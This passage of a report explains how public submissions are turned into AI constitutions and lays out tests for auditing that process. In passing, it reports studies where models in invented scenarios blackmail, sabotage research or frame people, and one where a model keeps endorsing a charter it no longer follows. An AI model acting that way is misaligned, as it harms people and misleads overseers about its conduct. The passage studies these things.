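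No study seems to have trained models on the same public statements merged or clustered in different ways. The closest experiments used ratings instead of statements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. People disagreed about most of the answers. The researchers handled the disagreement over toxicity in five ways, trained seven models on each version and measured how much less toxic the models became:

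| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But the methods also left different amounts of training data. Raters were unanimous on only about 15 percent of the answers, so the method that required unanimity discarded most of the data, which could explain its poor result. The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, since each produces about one rating per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, about twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's.

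A project could reduce toxicity by exaggerating the views of its most cautious participants, so lower toxicity does not necessarily mean the model reflects what the raters wanted.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, came closer to measuring fidelity. They trained models on an existing set of ratings from 1,394 people in several countries and varied how much each person's ratings counted. One model learned from everyone equally. A second learned only from a panel of 145 people, chosen by a lottery that matched the panel to US adults on seven characteristics such as age and religion. A third learned from everyone, with each person's ratings weighted by their chance of being on such a panel.

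The researchers then tested the models against the 75 principles from Anthropic's public project. They had a language model write 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all, and rank the models' answers five times. None of the models had trained on the constitution itself, but researchers could use the same method to check whether a model trained on it follows it.

The panel's model beat the equal-weight model 62 percent of the time, while the weighted model beat the equal-weight model only 52 percent of the time. This gap is puzzling if the panel did well because it was representative. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone in this way gives the same training goal as averaging over all the panels the lottery could have chosen, so the weighted model should have gained about as much as a typical panel's model.

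Most of the panel's advantage may have come from something else, such as which 145 people the lottery happened to choose. The panel's model also went through its data about 20 times, compared with twice for the equal-weight model, because it had a tenth as much data and the same number of training steps. The researchers retrained it with fewer steps and the models ranked in the same order, so the extra passes are probably not the whole explanation. Training models on several different panels would show how much of the advantage depended on who was chosen.

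A change in the principles can also affect one model very differently from another. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models different medical-ethics guidelines as standing instructions. Guidance from the World Health Organization produced the best overall scores on clinical dilemmas for eight of the ten, but it reduced Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25 out of 2. On a second set of questions, it slightly raised that model's score, from 1.70 to 1.72. Testing a draft constitution this way takes little work because it requires no retraining, but a project that used one model and one set of questions could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

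### Weight in a long document

In the 2023 project, training drew one principle at random from the list for each comparison, so a principle's share of the list determined how often training used it. That calculation does not work for the long documents that developers now favor. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, for example, is over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and training does not draw one sentence from it at random for each comparison.

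*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this kind of document. In one method, the researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write situations where a user needs advice on a difficult ethical problem. Claude then drafted a response and rewrote it to fit the relevant section as closely as possible. In another, they trained the model on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well.

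Both methods had large effects. The researchers tested models in invented situations that gave them a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The original model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on examples of an assistant behaving well in such situations reduced this only to 15 percent, while examples that also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. The advice examples worked at least as well with far less data, but without the final rewriting the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

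With this kind of training, the weight of a public principle depends on how many situations and documents come from its part of the constitution. Suppose a developer divides a constitution into 100 sections and writes the same number of situations for each. A principle about access for people with disabilities would get 1 percent of the situations if it had its own section, but if it were a sentence in a section on fairness, it would share that 1 percent with the section's other sentences. Merging two sentences within a section would not change the section's share. Where the developer divides the document would matter more, and the public has no part in that decision.

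Other training methods leave the weighting partly to a judge model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a model on documents describing a constitution's rules and on questions where one of the rules applied. The judge then checked each answer against the constitution and supplied the reward. A rule's influence would depend on how many questions involved it and how strictly the judge applied it.

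*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests that examples can matter far more than the amount of text. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter with seven rules for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent.

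Models also followed rules less often when training included no examples of them. When the later training demonstrated only five of the seven rules, one model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a second model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were even smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

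Baines and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not apply to Anthropic's methods. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training, but this training also rewarded harmless behavior, so it supported the constitution. Together, the two studies suggest that adding a public principle to a long document could have little effect if the developer writes no examples for it or if other training works against it.

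Asking the model about the principle would not reveal the problem. After the 164 examples turned the model in Baines and colleagues' experiment toward profit, it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before.

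## How to audit the process

Developers can test most of these choices before they train a model. An audit is meant to find both mistakes and principles that would have been different if other, equally careful people had done the work.

The table lists seven tests. Researchers have used several of them on other kinds of data, but nobody seems to have run the full set on public input. The costs are rough estimates for a project the size of Anthropic's in 2023, which had 1,127 submissions.

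| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Rough cost | Tried on public input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the fate of every submission and the sources of every principle | Lost submissions and principles with no source | Poor decisions that staff recorded correctly | 10 hours, if staff do it as they work | In part, by Anthropic |
| 2. Check a random sample of discarded statements | Careless or overly strict screening | Rare mistakes | Half a day | Apparently not |
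| 3. Have a second team repeat the work | Choices the first team did not notice making | Misreadings that both teams share | As much as the first analysis | For single steps, by Anthropic |
| 4. Run a multiverse analysis | Ideas that depend on the analyst's choices | Options that nobody listed | Several days | Two versions only, by OpenAI |
| 5. Plant statements of known content | Mistakes the auditor expects | Mistakes the auditor does not expect | One or two days | Apparently not |
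| 6. Ask participants about the principles | Changes of meaning | The views of people who do not reply | $1,000 for 400 people | Apparently not, though researchers have done it for summaries |
| 7. Compare models given rival lists | Whether the choices change behavior | Behavior outside the test prompts | Low for prompting, high for training | One pair of models, by Anthropic |

### Tracing every submission

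For each submission, the record should show whether staff removed it, participants voted it down, someone merged it with others, or it became a principle on its own. For each principle, it should list the submissions behind it. An auditor can then trace any submission to its outcome and any principle back to its sources, and check that the totals add up.

Anthropic's published material allows a rough version of this check:

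| Stage | Statements at the start | Statements lost | Statements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,127 | 852 | 275 |
| Selection | 275 | About 162 | About 113 |
| Merging | About 113 | About 38 | 75 |

The totals are plausible, but the individual entries are incomplete. Most of the 852 removals have no published reason, and the merged statement about diversity is listed with the wrong sources. An auditor who looked up the sources of every principle would have found that mistake in minutes.

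Keeping the record takes about 30 seconds per submission if staff fill it in as they go. Reconstructing it later takes far longer and relies on memory. Either way, the record will omit decisions that staff didn't notice they were making, such as taking "safe" to mean physically safe.

### Checking what was thrown away

To check the screening, an auditor draws 59 discarded statements at random and asks reviewers whether each one deserved to go. If none was wrongly discarded, the error rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. This is because, if 5 percent of the discarded statements were mistakes, the chance of drawing 59 without finding one would be only

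0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

Passing this test still leaves room for mistakes. Five percent of Anthropic's 852 removals would be about 42 statements, more than half the number of principles in the final list. To show that the error rate was below 1 percent, reviewers would have to read about 240 of the removals. If they found three mistakes among the 59, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5 percent, but the true rate could be nearly 13 percent, or more than 100 statements.

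The auditor can mix the 59 rejected statements with 59 accepted ones and have two reviewers judge them separately. The reviewers should not know what the moderators decided, but they need the list of accepted statements to judge supposed duplicates.

The auditor should sample the removed statements separately for each reason for removal. Suppose moderators removed 800 statements as duplicates and 52 as infeasible. The infeasibility removals are the most debatable, but a random sample of 59 from all the removed statements would include only about three or four of them, so it would be better to read all 52.

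Reviewers can tell whether a removal followed the rules, but a vote is needed to learn whether participants would have supported the statement. Giving 59 discarded statements 139 votes each, the average per statement in Anthropic's project, would take about 8,200 votes, or about eight from each participant.

### Repeating the work with a second team

Social scientists have tested how much results depend on the analyst by giving many teams the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings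 of their work readily explained the differences.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had similar results in a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams drew two conclusions, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. The organizers cataloged the teams' decisions in detail, but these decisions explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the numerical results. The organizers suspect that much of the rest came from choices so small that researchers did not notice making them.

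In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Per Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data included two measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, in areas as different as pensions and housing. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had meant to reproduce the common situation of researchers who have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

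Engzell's objection matters for public input because an instruction such as "turn these statements into principles" is even vaguer. If two teams produce different lists, the reason may be that they understood the task differently, rather than that they understood the statements differently. A second team should therefore receive the same written instructions as the first, and the auditor should compare the teams' work after each step as well as at the end. Both studies show that careful analysts can disagree widely, but because the studies concerned statistical estimates, they don't show how much analysts would disagree about short statements.

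The second team needs the raw submissions and votes, but should not see the first team's codebook, merges or principles. When both lists are ready, someone from neither team matches the principles on one list to those on the other, without knowing which team wrote which list. If each list has 75 principles and 60 of them match, the 15 left over on each side depended on who did the work. The teams can then trace those 30 principles back to the step where the teams made different choices.

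Evidence from AI agents suggests that it is important to keep the teams apart. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the same stock-market data. In trial runs without strict separation, some agents found and copied others' work. In the main experiment, written reviews by other AI agents barely reduced the differences between the estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced them sharply, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. A second team's agreement with the first is therefore weak evidence if it comes only after seeing the first team's list.

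### Multiverse analysis

A second team shows the result of one other set of choices. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports how the results vary. It is broader than a typical sensitivity analysis, which often checks only whether one particular assumption biases the result (*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, 2025).

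Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the method by reanalyzing research on whether women's religiosity changes with their fertility over the menstrual cycle. The original paper had reported that it did, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for preparing the data, such as which days to count as fertile and whom to exclude. These options gave 180 combinations for the first of the original paper's two experiments. Steegen et al. dropped 60 as inconsistent, and only 7 of the remaining 120 produced a statistically significant effect.

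In the second experiment, 88 of 210 combinations did. Much depended on how analysts classified women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean single or in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose. Public-input projects could use their own multiverses to find similar ambiguities. If the results depend on whether "respectful" means polite or obedient, for example, organizers should ask participants which they mean.

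Suppose the organizers of a consultation identify three reasonable options at each of four steps:

| Step | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Remove infeasible and vague statements | Remove only vague ones | Keep both kinds |
| Merging | Merge nothing | Merge statements that require the same thing | Merge everything on the same theme |
| Grouping participants | Two groups, by votes | Three groups, by votes | Groups by age |
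| Choosing | The 75 statements with the highest product of group agreement rates | The 75 with the highest agreement in the least supportive group | Every statement with 80 percent agreement in all groups |

Combining these options gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 lists. For each idea, the auditor counts how many of the lists keep it. Invented results might look like this:

| Idea | Lists that keep it | Share | When it is missing |
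|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 81 | 100% | Never |
| Be accessible to people with disabilities | 78 | 96% | Only with theme-wide merging, three groups and the 80 percent rule |
| Report illegal activity | 54 | 67% | Whenever screening removes infeasible statements |
| Give an opinion when asked | 27 | 33% | Under two of the three rules for choosing |
| Never joke about religion | 9 | 11% | Except with age groups and the 80 percent rule |

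The auditor compares the options at each step to find which step most affects whether an idea is included. Each option is used to produce 27 lists. Reporting illegal activity is in none of the 27 lists produced with the strictest screening and in all 54 of the others. At the other three steps, it is in 18 of the 27 lists for every option. Screening alone therefore determines whether this idea is included, so the developer can concentrate on whether that screening rule was right.

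The developer could treat an idea as secure if it appears in at least 95 percent of the lists, which here means 77 of the 81. Whether to include an idea that appears in 5 to 76 lists depends on the analyst, so the developer could put those ideas to a second vote or adopt them with a published explanation. These limits are arbitrary, so the developer should set them before seeing the results.

The auditor also needs a rule for deciding when a list keeps an idea, because a merged principle may contain only part of it. Under a strict rule, the idea would count as kept only if no answer could follow the principle and still violate the idea.

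### What the 81 lists can and cannot show

An idea's share of the lists depends on which options the auditor included, so it doesn't measure public support or the probability that the idea belongs in the constitution. For example, adding a fourth screening option that also removed infeasible statements would raise the number of lists to 108 and cut the share for reporting illegal activity from 67 to 50 percent, without any change in participants' views.

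Steegen et al. acknowledge that listing the reasonable options is subjective, but argue that showing a single result is more misleading. Dividing the work can limit this subjectivity. When Gao and Xiao examined ten published studies, one AI agent listed the possible choices and another rejected invalid ones before anyone had seen a result. In three of the studies, the second agent rejected the choice behind the study's main finding. An auditor of public input could likewise have one person propose options and another remove any that are unreasonable or repetitive.

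Some combinations may produce identical lists. For example, if one rule for choosing were overall support, the grouping of participants would not matter, and 27 of the combinations would produce only nine distinct lists. The auditor should count each distinct list once.

An idea can also move on and off the list because too few people voted on it. To separate this from the effect of the choices, the auditor can draw random samples of participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and rebuild each list from their votes. With 100 samples, that makes 8,100 lists. If an idea comes and goes while the choices stay the same, more people need to vote on it, but more votes will not help if it comes and goes only when the choices change.

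Software can do most of this work. People would need to merge the largest set of statements only twice, once under each merging rule. Stricter screening would then remove statements from the finished merges, though someone would have to check the wording of any merge that lost a source. Three options at each of seven steps would make 2,187 lists, but a random sample of 100 would be enough to estimate each idea's share to within about 10 percentage points.

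The main practical obstacle is a lack of votes. Participants in Anthropic's project never voted on the 852 statements moderators removed, so nobody can calculate which would have cleared the cut-off. Organizers who want to test their screening have to collect votes on at least a sample of the statements they remove.

A multiverse also leaves out any choice its designers did not think of. Breznau and colleagues simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models, in which 23 decisions explained about 16 percent of the variation in results. A much longer list of decisions explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the real teams' results, so real research was much less predictable than the simulation. A second team can reveal choices that belong in the multiverse, which is a good reason to run the second-team test first.

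### Planting statements of known content

An auditor can test moderators and coders by giving them statements whose correct treatment the auditor already knows. Marston and colleagues tested language models in a similar way, using invented interviews, but no public-input project seems to have tried this on its own staff.

An auditor could check for bias against people who write less fluently by writing 20 reasonable requests, each in a fluent version and a clumsy one with the same meaning. Moderators would reject whichever version they saw second as a duplicate, so the two versions must go to different teams. Each team receives ten fluent requests and the clumsy versions of the other ten, mixed into its copy of the raw data.

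Suppose the teams accept 18 of the 20 fluent versions but only 11 of the clumsy ones. If seven requests passed only in the fluent version and the other 13 got the same result both ways, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2 percent of the time. The auditor could also test merging by planting two requests that conflict on the same topic, such as one for frank medical advice and one for no medical advice, and checking whether anyone combines them.

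The auditor should run this test on a copy of the data so that no planted statement reaches voters or the published results. Staff should know that some statements may be planted, but not which ones. They might then work more carefully than usual, so the test probably underestimates the normal error rate.

### Asking participants whether the principles say what they meant

Neither developer showed participants its final wording. An auditor can show each participant their own statement beside the principle it became and ask whether the principle matches what they meant. People often agree with anything that sounds reasonable, so the auditor should show some participants a principle on the same topic that came from a different statement. If 85 percent accept the principle based on their own statement and 70 percent accept the substitute, most of the apparent approval comes from politeness or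 from how general the principles are.

Participants should also see two answers to a prompt and say which one fits their original request. Someone who approves of "Choose the response that is least scary" may still choose the frightening ghost story when a user has asked for one. Asking only about the wording could miss this problem with the template.

Paying 400 people $15 an hour for ten minutes each would cost $1,000, plus recruitment fees. The margin of error on an approval rate of 85 percent would be about 3.5 points. But spreading 400 people over 75 principles would leave only about five per principle, so it would be better to concentrate on the principles whose wording changed most.

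Many participants are willing to return, as about two-thirds did for Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up study. Those who return may be more satisfied or more interested in AI than those who don't, so the auditor should compare the two groups' original statements.

A language model is a poor substitute for the participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that general-purpose models were bad at predicting people's ratings of summaries. Also, only the participant who made an ambiguous statement can settle what it meant.

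### Comparing models given rival lists

For the last test, an auditor could take the published list of principles and the list from the multiverse that differs from it most, give each to the same model as standing instructions, and compare the model's answers. At least half of the prompts should concern subjects on which the lists differ, because a model will probably answer a question about cooking the same way under two lists that differ on political opinions.

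The auditor also has to measure how much the answers vary when the list stays the same. Suppose two runs with the same list give substantially different answers to 8 percent of 500 prompts. If runs with rival lists differ on 10 percent, the change of list may have had no effect, but a difference of 30 percent would clearly show one. Anthropic's 2023 comparison lacked such a baseline.

Testing principles by prompting a model takes little compute but cannot fully replace training. A prompted model receives the whole list at once, so removing a repeated principle may make little difference. In the training method Anthropic used, removing it would reduce how often the idea came up. Merging repeated principles could therefore show little effect in a prompting test and still affect a trained model. A developer that plans to train on the list should train at least two models on each version, using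 different random seeds.

### What to decide in advance

Analysts who make their choices after seeing the results can unintentionally favor the results they prefer. To guard against this, researchers can preregister their plans, which means publishing them before they begin. A public-input project can preregister its questions, reasons for removing statements, test for duplicates, selection rule and the options for its multiverse analysis.

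Organizers should register any language models and prompts they plan to use, and later report every combination they tried, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. Otherwise readers have almost no way to tell whether someone picked a model and prompt because they gave the preferred result.

Organizers can't register the full analysis plan in advance when answers are open-ended, because nobody can write a good codebook before reading some of them. They could instead register it in two stages. They would publish the general rules before collecting answers, then write the codebook using a random fifth of the answers and publish it before anyone coded the rest. They could still change the codebook later if they recorded each change and the reason.

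Registration does not replace a multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. point out that a registered analysis is still only one of many reasonable ones, and registering it does not show whether the others would give the same result. A developer could register an 80 percent cut-off in good faith and still end up with a list that would look very different at 75 percent.

### What to publish and how to protect privacy

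Anthropic and OpenAI have already published more than many organizations do. Huang and colleagues released anonymized statements and votes, and the code notebook they used to create the constitution. They also set their screening criteria in advance and had several people do the merging separately. OpenAI released participants' input as a public dataset and described the proposals it adopted and some it did not. Hitzig and colleagues published full and core versions of their rubrics, which amount to a multiverse with two branches.

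Huang and colleagues list "sensitivity analyses on methodological choices" as possible future work, and Hitzig and colleagues call such analyses an important next step for their cleaning and pruning.

Besides the raw data, a project should publish its instructions to staff and models, the merges each person made separately, the record of every submission, and all 81 lists.

Publishing answers in people's own words can reveal who they are even after names are removed, since someone might mention a rare illness and the small town where they teach. Demographic details add to this privacy risk, which is partly why Huang and colleagues left them out of their analysis. But an auditor needs those details to check whether moderators treated groups differently.

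A project can reduce this conflict by keeping two versions of its data. The public version would omit demographic details and mark where identifying passages were removed. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement would see the complete version and publish only totals for reasonably large groups. Organizers have to ask participants for permission before the consultation begins, since many will be hard to reach afterward.

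### Who should do the audit

The people who wrote the principles should not choose the sample or decide which options count as reasonable, because they have an interest in showing that their list is sound. An outside auditor is better placed to judge, but may depend on the developer for money and data. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor draw the samples, see the raw submissions and publish the results whatever they are.

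An organization that helped run the consultation cannot audit it independently. In Anthropic's project, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions, so someone else would have had to audit the moderation. A small panel of participants could also take part in the audit, since they might disagree with professional researchers about which statements were too vague to keep.

AI agents can do some of the work, but whoever writes their instructions can influence what they find. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, varying the model and its instructions. Agents told to look for support for a hypothesis found it much more often than agents told it was implausible. The gap in how often they found support was 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and most eager instructions, depending on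 the dataset. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for poor methods, but a clear gap remained among those that passed.

A developer could similarly get a favorable audit by telling its agents that the published constitution is probably right. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the full instructions along with the data and code. For public input, it would also help if someone with no stake in the result wrote the instructions.

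### The objection that an audit costs too much

A full audit can cost more than the consultation. Paying 1,000 people $15 an hour for 15 minutes comes to $3,750. A second team might need several weeks, and training extra models could cost far more. Spending money on an audit instead of more participants could make the results less representative.

Cheaper AI has weakened this objection. Gao and Xiao report that the experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it imitated took about 27 person-years of work. Their later method cost tens of dollars per published study. But the agents considered a narrower range of approaches than human teams had, and each family of models had its own tendencies. Several AI teams from different companies would therefore usefully supplement one human team, but they wouldn't be a good substitute for it.

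When the principles will shape a widely used model, the amount of auditing should depend on how many people the model affects, not on the price of the consultation. A $4,000 survey that changes how a chatbot answers millions of people deserves more checking than one that produces an internal memo. The developer can still save money by running the cheapest tests first. If almost every idea appears in nearly all 81 lists, the developer has little reason to train models on rival versions.

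### A minimum version for a small team

A team with a week and little money could do the following:

1. Publish the screening, merging and selection rules before collecting answers.
2. Record what happens to every submission, with a reason for each removal and the sources of each principle.
3. Ask two people from outside the project to check 59 discarded statements mixed with 59 accepted ones.
4. Ask one outsider to screen and merge a random 200 submissions without seeing the team's work, then compare the results.
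5. Choose two options at each of three steps and publish the eight resulting lists, with the number that keep each idea.
6. Show 50 participants the principles that came from their statements and ask whether the wording is right.

One outsider is far fewer than 29 or 73 teams, but *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) notes that comparing even a few analysts can add useful perspectives. Eight lists can show which ideas remain under the most obvious alternatives. With 50 participants, an approval rate of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points, which is precise enough to detect widespread misreadings but not to judge single principles.

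If the team has time for only one of these steps, it should keep the record. Someone else can do most of the other checks later from a complete record and the original answers, but without the record, nobody can reliably reconstruct why a moderator removed a statement two years earlier.
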